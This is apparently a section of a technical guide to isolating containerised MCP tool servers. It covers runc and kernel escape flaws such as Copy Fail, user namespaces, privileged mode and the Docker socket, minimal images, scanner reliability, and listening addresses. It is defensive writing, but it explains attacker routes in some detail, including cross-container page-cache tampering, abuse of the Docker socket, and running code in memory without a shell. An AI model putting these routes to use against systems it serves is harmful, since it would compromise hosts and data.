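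Running the server as a non-root user worked as a defence because the kernel applies ordinary file permissions to `/proc`. Only UID 0, which owns `core_pattern`, can write to it. When runc mistakenly mounted the file as writable, the file's owner and permissions didn't change, so a server running as UID 10001 would still have got a "permission denied" error when it tried to write. The `no-new-privileges` option matters because a setuid program in the image could otherwise give the server's process UID 0.

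AppArmor and SELinux each block only one of the masking and console flaws, and not the same one. An attacker could also use the redirected-write flaw to start the container without its label, and then exploit either of the other two. CNCF says that AppArmor and SELinux can help against some of the attacks, which is true when the flaws are considered separately. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-52881* repeats the maintainers' stronger conclusion that neither protects against the full redirected-write attack.

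A non-root user only helps if the attacker can't choose the user. An attacker who writes a malicious image can leave out `USER` or set it to root. An operator can override this when starting the container, with `--user 10001:10001`, but Docker has no matching option for builds, where the container file sets the user for each step. Rootless mode also applies to builds.

### User namespaces and rootless mode

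In GitLab's copy of the advisory, the maintainers recommend that everyone use user namespaces and call them one of the best protections against container escapes. The maintainers of LXC, an older container system, treat any container without a user namespace as insecure by design.

A user namespace also limits root's capabilities. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* gives the example of `CAP_SYS_MODULE`, which normally lets a process load code into the kernel but has no effect in a pod with its own user namespace. (A pod is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts as a unit.) Kubernetes gives every pod on a machine a different range of user IDs, so a process that escapes from one pod doesn't own the files of another. Docker's `userns-remap` uses one range for all containers, which protects the host but doesn't keep the containers' user IDs separate from each other.

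Kubernetes made user namespaces a stable feature in version 1.36, released in April 2026, ten years after the first proposal (Kubernetes, 2026). One obstacle was that Kubernetes had to change the owner of every file on a mounted volume before a remapped container could use it, which was very slow for large volumes. Newer kernels translate the IDs when they mount the volume, without changing the files on disk. The feature is still off unless the pod's configuration contains `hostUsers: false`. It needs Linux 6.3 or later in practice, and it doesn't work with NFS network storage or with pods that share the host machine's network.

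Kubernetes' stricter security policies reject containers that run as root unless the pod has a user namespace. This exception is reasonable for protecting the host machine, but root inside the container can still rewrite the server's code, so a user namespace would not protect the Kafka server's read-only mode from tampering.

Rootless mode goes a step further than remapping. With `userns-remap`, Docker's background service (its daemon) still runs as root, and so does runc. In rootless mode both run inside a user namespace under an ordinary account. The disadvantages are mostly practical:

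- Limits on processor time, memory and the number of processes need a recent version of the kernel's resource controls (cgroup v2) and the service manager systemd. Without them, Docker ignores the limits.
- A Japanese translation of Docker's documentation lists AppArmor as unsupported in rootless mode.
- Installing rootless mode doesn't remove an existing system-wide daemon. Docker recommends disabling the old one, because containers may otherwise go on running under it.

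A process that escapes a container running in rootless mode can still read the developer's private keys, so running the tool servers under a separate account is safer.

User namespaces have critics too. iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* divides container escapes into operator mistakes, flaws in programs such as runc, and flaws in the kernel. It agrees that user namespaces help with the first two, but cites an estimate that they more than triple the part of the kernel a container can reach. The estimate comes from Edera, a company that sells an alternative. The concern is still real because root inside a user namespace can use kernel functions that ordinary users can't. It applies less to the corrected project server, which runs as UID 10001 with every capability dropped. Most container software also stops a process from creating more user namespaces inside its container.

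### Copy Fail, a kernel flaw open to every user

None of the defences in the table fixes flaws in the kernel itself. On 29 April 2026, *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) disclosed CVE-2026-31431, a kernel flaw that any unprivileged user could exploit on almost every Linux distribution released since 2017. An AI tool found the flaw in a scan that took about an hour, after a researcher had suggested where to look.

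Linux keeps recently used file contents in memory, in the page cache, so that programs don't have to read the disk each time. The kernel also offers its encryption functions to ordinary programs through a type of socket called `AF_ALG`. A mistake in that code let a program change the cached copy of any file it could read. The file on disk stayed the same, but every program that opened it afterwards got the altered contents.

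On an ordinary machine, an attacker could use this to change a setuid program and become root. `no-new-privileges` blocks that route inside a container, but other routes remain because all containers on a machine share the kernel's page cache. Two containers built on `python:3.13` normally use the same stored copy of the Python library, and so the same cached copy. In a follow-up post, *Copy Fail: From Pod to Host*, Im (2026) altered a library from one container and affected a separate, hardened container on the same machine. Im also got from an unprivileged container to a root shell on the host.

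On the project server, this attack bypasses much of the protection that file ownership provides. Root owns `server.py`, its mode is 444 and the container's filesystem is read-only, but the attack only needs permission to read the file. Starting a fresh container doesn't reliably remove the change, because the new container uses the same image layer and the altered copy can stay in memory. Security scanners that check files on disk don't detect the change.

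Updating the kernel fixes the flaw. In *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, Stanescu (2026) lists fixed kernels for the affected Ubuntu releases and notes that the machine has to restart to use them. Many machines had no fixed kernel when the flaw became public, so Docker tried to block containers from accessing the vulnerable code.

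Docker (2026) describes two attempts. Version 29.4.2 of Docker Engine used seccomp, a kernel feature that filters the system calls (requests to the kernel) a process may make. The filter could recognise `AF_ALG` in the normal call for opening a socket, but Linux also has an older call that puts the details in the program's memory, where seccomp can't inspect them. Docker blocked the older call completely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs.

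Version 29.4.3 allowed the older call again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux. These rules apply when the kernel creates the socket, so they catch both calls, which seccomp couldn't do, although AppArmor and SELinux had been a weak defence against the runc flaws. The SELinux rule only works if the administrator has turned on Docker's SELinux support. If AppArmor is still unavailable in rootless mode, a rootless installation on Ubuntu has only the incomplete seccomp filter, and an unpatched kernel remains exposed.

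### A second kernel between the server and the host machine

Copy Fail crosses from one container to another because they share a kernel. Im lists two kinds of container that avoid this.

gVisor puts a program between the container and the host machine's kernel. This program acts as a kernel for the container: it answers most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own calls to the real kernel. Kata Containers and similar systems start each container or pod in a small virtual machine with a separate Linux kernel. Copy Fail could still damage the kernel inside such a virtual machine, but that kernel's page cache doesn't hold the host machine's files. *Dirty Frag*, a forum post about a related kernel flaw, describes a test of this kind with Firecracker, software for running small virtual machines. The exploit worked inside the virtual machine, and every attempt to reach the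 host machine from there failed.

gVisor adds work to each system call, so programs that constantly open files or network connections slow down. Some programs don't run at all, because gVisor doesn't support everything that Linux does. A small virtual machine is compatible with more software, but it has the usual costs of a virtual machine in memory and start-up time. It also needs hardware support for virtualization, which a rented cloud machine may not offer. The project server reads a few files and sends a few database queries, so either option would probably be fast enough. The extra setup is most worthwhile for someone who runs tool servers from unknown authors, or servers for several customers on one machine.

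Virtual machines have escape flaws too. In July 2026 researchers disclosed Januscape, CVE-2026-53359, a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Arnold (2026) reports in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that it affected every Ubuntu release. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, an attacker needs root inside the virtual machine and a host that offers nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines. A tool server has no use for nested virtualization, so an operator can turn it off. Running the server as a non-root user also helps, because the attacker would first need another flaw, such as Copy Fail in an unpatched guest kernel, to become root.

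A separate kernel doesn't protect what the operator deliberately gives the server. The project server would still have the database password and the mounted project folder if it ran in a virtual machine.

### Privileged mode and the Docker socket

Two common settings make an escape flaw unnecessary, because they give the container control of the host machine directly.

`docker run --privileged` gives a container every capability and access to the host's devices. It also turns off the seccomp filter, the AppArmor profile, and the masks and read-only mounts over `/proc`. In an ordinary Docker installation, root in such a container can write to `core_pattern` or open the host's disk without exploiting a vulnerability. Docker's *How does it work?* calls the flag insecure and describes an optional Docker Desktop feature that puts these containers in a user namespace so that they can't take over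 Docker Desktop's virtual machine.

People often use `--privileged` because a program needs one capability, such as changing network settings. Adding only that capability with `--cap-add` is much safer. On Kubernetes, if a pod has its own user namespace, `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, the capability for changing network settings, applies only to the pod's own network.

The Docker socket is the file `/var/run/docker.sock`, through which the `docker` command sends requests to the Docker daemon. A tool server that lets an agent start and stop containers needs access to the daemon, and the simplest way to provide it is to mount this socket. But a process that can use the socket can also ask the daemon to start a privileged container with the host's whole disk mounted. The daemon normally runs as root and carries out the request. An attacker who controls a container's configuration can therefore request a dangerous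 mount directly, without exploiting a flaw in runc.

A non-root user protects against this only if that user can't open the socket. When a non-root server gets a permission error, operators often add it to the group that owns the socket, which gives it the same control as root. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because this prevents changes to the file but not requests sent through it. In rootless mode, the daemon runs with an ordinary user's rights, so an attacker who uses the socket gets that user's account instead of the whole machine. A safer design leaves the socket out of the tool server and has a small separate service pass only a few fixed requests to Docker, such as restarting one named container.

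## Minimal images and what a 2026 scan of Docker Hub found

The corrected project server runs as an ordinary user and can't change its own code, but it still starts from `python:3.13`, a large base image with several hundred Debian packages, few of which the server uses. A smaller base has fewer packages that can contain flaws and gives an intruder fewer programs to work with. The benefit is hard to measure, though, because people usually judge it by the number of vulnerabilities a scanner reports, and that number varies widely between scanners.

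### How a flaw in one base image spreads

Docker Hub is the registry from which Docker downloads images by default. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) listed 12.7 million repositories there, each holding the versions of one image. Only 113 repositories account for 60.6% of the 663.8 billion recorded downloads, which Docker calls pulls. A random sample would have contained mostly little-used images, so the researchers ranked images by a score they call exposure.

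An image's exposure is its own pulls plus the pulls of images built on it. Alpine Linux, a very small distribution, has the highest exposure, with 11.8 billion pulls of its own and about 71 billion from images built on it. The researchers used layers to work out which images were built on which. An image that begins with `FROM python:3.13` contains all of the Python image's layers unchanged, and each layer can be identified in any image by its digest, a hash of its contents.

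A base image can itself be built on another image, as `python:3.13` is built on Debian. To avoid counting a pull twice, the score counts each image's pulls toward only one image in its chain of base images, the one with the most pulls of its own. If the project server were on Docker Hub, its few pulls would count toward either Python or Debian.

Images also inherit flaws from the images they are built on. The researchers found CVE-2026-27171, a flaw in the compression library zlib, in 23,013 of the scanned images whose layers they had mapped, and 1,129,391 other images descend from those. Some of the descendants may have replaced zlib in a later layer, but the researchers had mapped the layers of only 44% of the repositories, so they treat the figure as a minimum.

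When Debian fixes zlib, the fix reaches a running server only after the maintainers of the Python image rebuild it, the server's developer rebuilds on top of that, and whoever runs the server downloads the result and restarts. *Closing the Gap* (Hösl, Hofmann and Stöckle, 2026) examined 11,470 container files at one industrial company and found that the median file had gone 838 days without a revision. The images may be newer than the files, because a build system can rebuild an unchanged file every night, but the paper also cites an earlier study in which 70% of images used a parent more than five months out of date. On Docker Hub, Kapelinski and colleagues counted a median of 414 vulnerability findings in images updated within the past year and 1,085 in older ones.

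### What six scanners found, and how rarely they agreed

The researchers scanned the 52,895 images with the highest exposure, which account for 84.7% of all pulls. Three of their six scanners, Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner, look for known vulnerabilities by listing the packages in an image and checking each version against a database. Syft only lists the packages, Dockle checks settings, and TruffleHog searches for passwords and keys.

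| Finding | Share of images |
|---|---|
| At least one known vulnerability | 96.3% |
| At least one vulnerability rated critical | 93.4% |
| No dedicated user, so the container starts as root by default | 79.1% |
| Setuid or setgid programs | 60.1% |
| A possible credential in an environment variable or file | 19.5% |
| `sudo` installed | 7.9% |

Popular images were no safer. The correlation between an image's pulls and its number of distinct vulnerabilities was −0.01, which is practically zero.

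The 79.1% figure should be interpreted with some care, because many of these images are base images whose maintainers leave the choice of user to the developers who build on them. But developers often don't make that choice. In the company that Hösl and colleagues studied, 81.7% of container files ran as root.

The figure for critical vulnerabilities is the least reliable of the six. An image is counted as having a critical vulnerability if any of the three scanners rates anything in it as critical, and OSV-Scanner produced about half of the critical ratings although it reported the fewest vulnerabilities overall. None of the findings show that an attacker could exploit the flaw in the image where it was found.

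The study measured agreement by counting each vulnerability in each package of an image as one item. Of 80.7 million items, 2.7% were reported by all three scanners and 66.8% by only one. Even the best scanner missed about a third. These figures exaggerate the disagreement for two reasons. First, Trivy failed on a fifth of the images, mostly because several copies running at once competed for the same cache. If those images resemble the rest, excluding them would raise the agreement to only 3 or 4%. Second, the method counts two scanners as disagreeing if they report the same flaw under different package names, and the study doesn't show how often that happened.

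If a developer switches to a smaller base and Trivy's count falls from 400 to 20, the image has probably improved, but the number doesn't show by how much. Counts can be badly misleading. In *ORCA*, Bufalino, Blaise and Secci (2025) took an image based on `python:3.10.0` and deleted only the files in which Debian's package manager records what it has installed. All the software stayed, but Trivy's count fell from 1,164 vulnerabilities to 6, and the count from Google's scanner fell from 722 to 6. Microsoft's scanner still found the same 154. Amazon's scanner didn't scan the altered image and showed no error in its interface.

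A developer who strips an image by hand can easily delete those records too. About a tenth of the 600 popular images that Bufalino and colleagues surveyed had no such records. One way to check a low count is to see whether the scanner's package list includes something that is certainly in the image, such as OpenSSL. Kapelinski and colleagues recommend using at least two scanners with different databases.

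Even complete records cover only part of an image. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) compared the files in popular Debian and Ubuntu images with those that package managers account for. In the median image, 21% of files were unaccounted for, and every image had some. Many such files are harmless, and only about 1% of files were both unaccounted for and likely, it seemed, to affect how the program runs. But a scanner that works from package lists misses every unaccounted-for file.

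### Ways to make an image smaller

Deleting files at the end of a build doesn't make an image smaller or keep secrets out of it, because the earlier layers keep their contents. Reddypalle and colleagues found a GitHub token in the image of acme.sh, a popular tool for web certificates. One build instruction had copied the whole project folder, including the Git configuration file that contained the token. A later instruction deleted the file, but anyone could still extract it from the earlier layer and use the token to tamper with the project's code.

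A multi-stage build avoids this. The container file has more than one `FROM` line, each of which starts a fresh image, and only the last becomes the result. The earlier stages can contain compilers and test tools, and the developer copies over just what the server needs:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.13 AS build
COPY requirements.txt ./
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir --target=/packages -r requirements.txt

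FROM python:3.13-slim
WORKDIR /app
COPY --from=build /packages /packages
COPY --chmod=444 server.py ./
ENV PYTHONPATH=/packages
USER 10001:10001
CMD ["python", "server.py"]
```

`pip` compiles any code that needs compiling in the first stage, so the compiler stays out of the final image. `pip` also stores a record of each Python package next to the package's code, so copying the whole folder keeps the records that scanners look for. Copying a single system library, such as the one a PostgreSQL driver needs, would leave its Debian record behind. Bufalino and colleagues found that when a multi-stage build drops records in this way, no scanner, including their own, can recover them.

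The choice of base for the last stage matters more than the number of stages:

| Base | Shell | Package manager | C library |
|---|---|---|---|
| `python:3.13` | Yes | Yes | glibc |
| `python:3.13-slim`, the same Debian with fewer packages | Yes | Yes | glibc |
| `python:3.13-alpine` | Yes, a simple one | Yes | musl |
| Distroless, such as Google's images based on Debian | Normally no | No | Usually glibc |
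| `scratch`, an empty image | No | No | None |

A distroless image contains a language runtime and the libraries it needs, without the rest of a Linux distribution. An image labeled distroless may still include a shell. *Evaluating the security of containers through reduction of potentially vulnerable components* (Wager, 2024) noted that Chainguard's images, which the company called the next generation of distroless, came with one. `scratch` suits programs compiled into one self-contained file, as is common in Go. A Python server can run on it only if Python and everything Python depends on are added.

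EventCatalog, a documentation tool for event-driven software, offers a Model Context Protocol server. The server's security notes report that a multi-stage build, which keeps the build tools in a separate stage, cut the image from about 500 MB to 208 MB. This saves storage and download time, but the notes give no vulnerability counts before or after the change. The base image, `node:22.21.1-alpine3.21`, still has a shell, a package manager and a download tool.

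Some tools shrink a finished image by watching the program run and deleting the files it didn't open. *The Cure is in the Cause* (2023) notes that developers have tested these tools on few containers and that they fail on some. A tool server seems a poor candidate, because a function that no agent called during the test run may need the deleted files.

### Hardened catalogues and their terms

Developers who don't want to maintain a minimal base image can use one that someone else maintains. On 17 December 2025, Docker made its catalogue of more than 1,000 hardened images free under the Apache 2.0 licence (Docker, 2025). The images are based on Alpine or Debian, so a developer can often switch by changing one `FROM` line. It's FOSS's *Docker Makes Enterprise-Grade Hardened Images Free for All Developers* adds that the release included ready-made MCP servers for MongoDB, Grafana and GitHub.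 It also repeats Docker's claim of an attack surface up to 95% smaller, a best-case figure from Docker's own measurements.

Docker now offers these terms:

| Tier | Price | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Free | The full catalogue, with package lists, signatures and build records; fixes arrive when the original projects release them |
| Select | From $5,000 per repository | Critical fixes within seven days, versions for US government standards, up to five customisations |
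| Enterprise | On request | Unlimited customisation and access to Docker's own system packages |
| Extended Lifecycle Support | Add-on to Enterprise | Up to five more years of fixes after the original project stops |

For a small tool server, the free tier is probably enough, although the seven-day promise doesn't apply to it. InfoQ (2025) reports a developer's complaint on Reddit that Docker has moved free features behind a paywall before. The licence lets people keep using the images they have, but it doesn't oblige Docker to go on rebuilding them, and a hardened image without updates gradually accumulates unpatched vulnerabilities.

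The same developer questioned Docker's vulnerability figures. For each image, Docker publishes the full list of vulnerabilities and its own assessment of which ones an attacker could exploit in that image. Reading both is better than relying on the advertised "near-zero" count.

### How much risk goes with the deleted packages

Removing a package removes its flaws, including ones that nobody has discovered yet. Published studies report large but widely varying reductions. In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022), stripping unneeded files from machine-learning containers removed between 66% and 99% of known vulnerabilities. In *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis* (2020), a similar test on five images removed more than 70% of the vulnerabilities from one image and less than 1% from another, depending on how many packages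 the image could do without.

These percentages overstate the gain in safety. In one machine-learning container, one small package, `linux-libc-dev`, accounted for 462 of the reported vulnerabilities. It contains kernel headers, which are files for compiling programs that interact with the kernel. *SBOMproof* (2025) points out that kernel flaws reported for such packages are irrelevant in a container, because it runs on the host machine's kernel. Deleting `linux-libc-dev` therefore removes 462 vulnerabilities from the scanner's report but makes the container barely any safer.

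Wager examined some findings rated high or critical and concluded that attackers were very unlikely to exploit most of them. One is a flaw in the C library of `node:16-slim` that affects only PowerPC processors, which few people use to run containers. Another is a compiler flaw that matters only on ARM processors and that only an attacker who already has access can exploit. Wager still recommends minimal images, partly because company rules often require someone to deal with every such finding.

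Distroless images don't always have fewer vulnerabilities than full-size images. *Why Not Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Helm Charts?* (2023) cites a comparison by Haque and Babar in which several distroless images had more critical vulnerabilities than the full-size versions. An old distroless image can easily have more vulnerabilities than a recently rebuilt full-size one.

A smaller base also can't remove the code that an attacker's input to the project server passes through, which includes Python, the MCP software kit and the database driver. The packages a developer can delete are mostly ones the server never runs, so their flaws were already harder to reach. Those packages are more useful to an attacker who is already inside the container.

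### A real attack on a container without bash or curl

In December 2025, attackers began to exploit React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), a flaw in a widely used web framework. It let anyone who could send a request run code inside Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript on servers. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, the security company Hunt.io (2025) analysed 12,440 log lines from one victim, an application in a restricted container. The attackers could run commands there, but their attempts to install lasting malware failed.

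| What the attackers tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Downloading a bot with `wget` | The download finished, but the next command couldn't find the file |
| Downloading it with `curl` | Failed, because `curl` wasn't installed |
| Running a script with its own download code | Failed, because the script needed the shell `bash` and the container had only a simpler one |
| Installing scripts to keep the malware running | The container saved at least one script, but the command to start it couldn't find the file |
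| Becoming root with `sudo` | Failed nine times, because `sudo` wasn't installed |

Hunt.io credits the missing tools, and a time limit that cut off commands 1,084 times, with stopping the bot. The logs support this only in part. The missing `bash` clearly stopped one script, but the missing `curl` made little difference because `wget` worked. Having `sudo` might not have helped the bot either, since it normally gives root only to users an administrator has authorised. The bot was stopped because the downloaded files couldn't be found, and nobody established why.

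Other reports on the same flaw suggest that download tools matter to attackers. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, saw attackers use `wget` and `curl` to fetch and run their scripts. Wiz's *React2Shell* describes a script that collected passwords and keys and uploaded them with `curl`, `wget` or Python, whichever was available, so on a Python tool server it could always have used Python.

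A missing program can stop an attack, but mainly one that runs the same script against thousands of servers. An attacker targeting a particular server can read the error message and rewrite the script to use the programs that are installed.

### The interpreter that has to stay

Removing the shell does block the bug in the careless version of `read_file`, because Python runs shell commands through `/bin/sh`. Without it, every call to the tool fails, so the attacker's second command never runs and the developer would find the mistake in the first test.

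A flaw that lets an attacker run Python code is a different matter, because Python itself can do most of what the missing programs did:

| Task | Usual program | Part of Python that does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the database password | `env` | `os.environ` |
| Listing the project folder | `ls` | `os.listdir` |
| Downloading or uploading a file | `curl` or `wget` | `urllib.request` |

Node.js has equivalents for all of these. In the React2Shell attack, the attackers' code was already running inside Node.js, and they chose to start a shell because their scripts expected one.

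At the security conference DEF CON 31, Carlos Polop and Yago Gutiérrez showed that an attacker who can run code in Python or PHP can load other programs directly into the process's memory, according to Mouat's *Understanding attacker techniques in distroless containers*. The technique worked without a shell or a writable filesystem, so removing the shell wouldn't have stopped it, and neither would the `--read-only` option in the project server's start command. Mouat works for Chainguard, which sells minimal images, but accepts that both defences failed. Mouat replies that the technique is complicated and that the attacker first needs a flaw in the application. Both points are true, but nearly everything a minimal image is supposed to limit also requires such a flaw.

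Mouat also describes an older trick that uses the `openssl` program as a crude shell, since it can read, write and run files. Google's distroless images included `openssl` until Google removed it.

A Go server on an empty image gives an intruder much less to work with because the image has no interpreter. For a Python or Node server, restricting outgoing network connections is probably worth more than removing `curl`. The project server needs to reach only one database. If the network allows only that connection, neither `curl` nor `urllib.request` can send the customer table to an outside address.

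### Checking a claim of "distroless"

Some published tool servers lack security features that their container files list. *Code Executor MCP Server*, by aberemia24, runs code on an agent's behalf. The opening comments in its container file list "Minimal attack surface (distroless base)" among the security features, but the only `FROM` line names `node:22-alpine`. The file then installs Python and Deno, another JavaScript runtime, and its `CMD` line starts the server through `sh`, which a distroless image normally doesn't have.

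The Python and Deno installations are reasonable, since the server's job is to run code. But with them installed, a truly distroless base would protect this server very little.

According to the comments, the container also has a read-only filesystem, no capabilities, a system-call filter, resource limits and network isolation. A container file can't set any of these. They depend on the options the operator gives when starting the container, so anyone who runs the image with a plain `docker run` gets only Docker's defaults. The file does create and use a non-root user, as the comments state.

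Reading the last `FROM` line is the quickest check, but it only works if the file is available and really is the one behind the image. These commands list the relevant programs in the image itself:

```bash
id=$(docker create code-executor)
docker export "$id" | tar -tf - |
  grep -E '(^|/)(sh|bash|busybox|apk|apt|curl|wget|python3|node|deno)$'
docker rm "$id"
```

`docker create` prepares a container without starting it, so this is safer than opening a shell in an image from an unknown author. For the code executor, the list should include at least `sh`, `busybox`, `apk`, `wget`, `python3`, `node` and `deno`. An empty result doesn't prove that an image is minimal, because a program can have another name, as the `openssl` case shows.

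### Patching, debugging and the C library

The most dependable benefit of a small image is less maintenance. Kapelinski and colleagues found a median of 205 components per image, any of which can need an update. Of the findings rated high or critical, 76.9% were in operating-system packages and 21.7% in packages for languages such as Go, JavaScript and Python. A smaller base therefore addresses the larger share, but the developer still has to update the entries in `requirements.txt`. The remaining alerts are also easier to take seriously, because someone who gets four findings may read them all but is unlikely to read 885, the median per image in the study.

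Minimal images are harder to debug. Learnk8s (2022) shows that when a developer tries to open a shell in a distroless container, Docker reports that `/bin/sh` doesn't exist. The test in the MCP Server Security Standard that runs `whoami` inside the container would fail for the same reason. Kubernetes can attach a temporary container with debugging tools to a running pod, which is better than leaving those tools in the image permanently. For a local server, the developer can keep a second version of the image on the slim base and use it only for testing.

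Alpine can cause compatibility problems because it uses the C library musl, while Debian uses glibc. Nearly every program depends on a C library for basic operations such as opening files, and a program compiled for glibc may not start on Alpine. Many Python packages contain compiled parts, and if a package has no version for musl, `pip` tries to compile it, which requires the compiler that a small image is meant to leave out. A multi-stage build solves this only if both stages use Alpine. For the project server, `python:3.13-slim` is the easier choice, and a distroless Debian image with the same Python version is a sensible next step once the server works.

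Some programs need system packages. A maintainer quoted in *Why Not Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Helm Charts?* gave this as the reason for not moving every image to a distroless base.

### Pinning a base image by its digest

The publisher of a tag such as `3.13-slim` can point it at a different image at any time. Publishers deliver fixes this way, but attackers can exploit it too. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) describes attacks in which somebody with a publisher's valid credentials pushed an image that didn't match its source code. One target was Trivy, a scanner that many developers use to check their images.

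A developer can prevent such a swap by adding the image's digest:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.13-slim@sha256:<digest>
```

Docker then accepts only an image whose contents produce that hash. This guarantees that the image is the one the developer chose, although it may have been bad from the start. EventCatalog's server pins only a version tag, which doesn't ensure reproducible builds, contrary to its notes. The publisher can move the tag, and the build also installs the latest Alpine updates, so two builds a month apart can differ even if the tag doesn't move.

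Pinning an image to a digest blocks security fixes as well as malicious changes. A server pinned in January still has January's zlib in December, however often the developer rebuilds it. Tools such as Renovate and Dependabot can detect a new digest and propose the update. Waiting a few days before accepting a routine update gives other people time to notice a malicious one, but an urgent security fix shouldn't have to wait. Someone also has to accept the proposals, and at the company that Hösl and colleagues studied, 70% of container files had not changed in more than a year.

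## Listening addresses and published ports in the 2026 registry census

Running the project server as an ordinary user on a small image doesn't stop a stranger from sending it a `query_database` request. The request can reach the server only if the server's listening address and, in a container, the host machine's forwarding rules allow it. A 2026 census of the official MCP registry found that many developers choose the most open listening address, but in a container that choice alone doesn't determine who can reach the server.

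### What the census counted

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) listed all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026 and found source code on GitHub for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched the code for 31 text patterns in eight classes of weakness. In one class, unauthenticated network exposure, most matches were lines that made the server listen on all network interfaces, turned authentication off, or let pages from any website read the server's replies (a wildcard CORS rule).

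This was the most common class, matching 1,373 servers, or 9.57% of those scanned. The next most common, dependencies without a fixed version, matched 2.96%.

Text patterns raise false alarms, so Kraishan checked 414 items by hand: 42 findings from each of the seven classes that had any, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Of the 42 exposure findings, 30 were real, which gives a precision of about 0.71. Multiplying the observed share by the precision gives the corrected share:

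| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 1,373 ÷ 14,353 | 9.57% |
| Precision | 30 ÷ 42 | 0.71 |
| Corrected share | 9.57% × 0.71 | 6.8% (6.83% with unrounded precision) |

That is about 980 servers. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.40% to 7.92%, mostly because 42 findings are a small sample. The correction changes the estimate much more for some other classes. Command injection, the kind of bug in the careless version of `read_file`, fell from 1.06% to 0.18% because only 7 of its 42 findings were real.

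Kraishan treats the corrected figures as lower bounds because the calculation removes false alarms but does not account for weaknesses the scanner missed. The hand check found two missed problems in the 120 unflagged files, neither of them an exposure.

### Defaults as the cause

Kraishan attributes these numbers more to defaults than to attackers. The three kinds of line are the easiest way to get a server working with current templates and frameworks. Kraishan recommends changing the frameworks so that a new server listens on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, by default, refuses wildcard origins outside development, and requires authentication unless the developer explicitly turns it off.

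This is probably right about exposure, since developers gain nothing by leaving their own servers open to strangers. But Kraishan didn't trace the affected servers to particular templates, so the link to defaults is an inference from how often the same lines recur. The evidence about attackers is weaker because the scanner, which found no poisoned tool descriptions, could only recognise undisguised ones.

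Choosing popular projects does little to help users avoid exposed servers. There was almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its number of findings. Among the most popular tenth, though, 7.5% had a finding that Kraishan rates as high severity, compared with 11.1% of all scanned servers. Most high-severity findings were exposures.

The scan read at most 40 files per repository, and the only programming languages it covered were Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. A server written in Go could therefore count as scanned even if the scanner had read only its configuration files. One person did all the hand checks. A third of the registry had no code to scan, so the 6.83% may not hold for all 21,643 servers.

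Above all, Kraishan didn't run any of the servers or send requests to live ones, which other researchers have done in internet scans. A line that opens a server to the network may belong to an optional mode that nobody uses, or the server may run behind a proxy that requires a password. A more basic problem is that a server in a container normally has to listen on all interfaces to be reachable.

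### Loopback inside a container

A container normally has its own network namespace, so its loopback address is separate from the host machine's. According to the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*, a network namespace also isolates routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers, so two containers can both listen on port 8000.

A server that listens only on loopback inside a container can't be reached through a published port. Python Speed's *Connection refused?* demonstrates this with Python's built-in web server, listening on 127.0.0.1 port 8000. A browser can load the page when the server runs directly on the machine, but reports that the connection was refused or reset when the same command runs in a container started with `-p 8000:8000`. Docker forwards the connection to the container's external address, such as 172.17.0.2, where nothing is listening.

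The usual solution is to make the server listen on 0.0.0.0, which means every interface in its network namespace. In an ordinary container, those are the loopback interface and a virtual one that connects the container to a Docker network. The developer could specify the virtual interface's address instead, but Docker assigns that address when the container starts, and it can change.

A source scan can't distinguish a correctly configured container from an open server, because the source code of both contains `0.0.0.0`. They differ in the options passed to `docker run`. A repository may suggest options in its instructions or record them in a Compose file, but the person who runs the server can use others.

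This also limits Kraishan's proposed fix. A framework that listens on loopback by default protects a developer who runs a server directly on a laptop, but a developer who packages the same server for a container has to override that default before any client can connect. After that, who can connect depends on the host machine's publishing rule.

### Four ways to start the project server

Suppose the developer switches the project server from stdio to Streamable HTTP on port 8000. It listens on 0.0.0.0 and doesn't check who sends a request. Leaving out the hardening options from earlier, the developer could start it in four ways:

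```bash
docker run project-server
docker run -p 127.0.0.1:8000:8000 project-server
docker run -p 8000:8000 project-server
docker run --network host project-server
```

The three parts of `-p 127.0.0.1:8000:8000` are the host address, the host port and the container port. The table shows who can connect on Linux with Docker Engine 28 or later. Its last column shows what would happen if the server listened on 127.0.0.1 instead.

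| Start option | Server listens on 0.0.0.0 | Server listens on 127.0.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No published port | Programs on the host machine, and containers on the same Docker network | Only programs in the container |
| `-p 127.0.0.1:8000:8000` | The same, but programs on the host machine can now use 127.0.0.1:8000 | Only programs in the container |
| `-p 8000:8000` | Any machine that can reach the host machine, and containers on every Docker network | Only programs in the container |
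| `--network host` | Any machine that can reach the host machine, unless a firewall blocks it | Programs on the host machine, and other containers with `--network host` |

Publishing no port keeps other machines out but doesn't completely isolate the server. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that all ports of a container on a bridge network, the usual kind, are open to the host machine and to other containers on that network. Containers started without a `--network` option all join the same default network. If the developer also runs a malicious tool server in a container there, it can connect to the project server and request the customer table. Starting the project server on a separate network, created with `docker network create`, prevents this.

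**Publishing to 127.0.0.1** suits a server whose clients all run on the same machine. If that machine is shared, every account on it can connect. The user's browser also runs there, so a web page may be able to reach the server through it. A container with host networking can connect too. The Kafka server is published with start commands that contain `--network host`, so it could connect to the project server at 127.0.0.1:8000.

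**Publishing without an address** is the shortest form and the one most tutorials use. Docker calls it "insecure by default" because it makes the port available on every address the host machine has. The port is then usually open to everyone on the office network if the host is an office laptop, or to the whole internet if it is a rented server with a public address.

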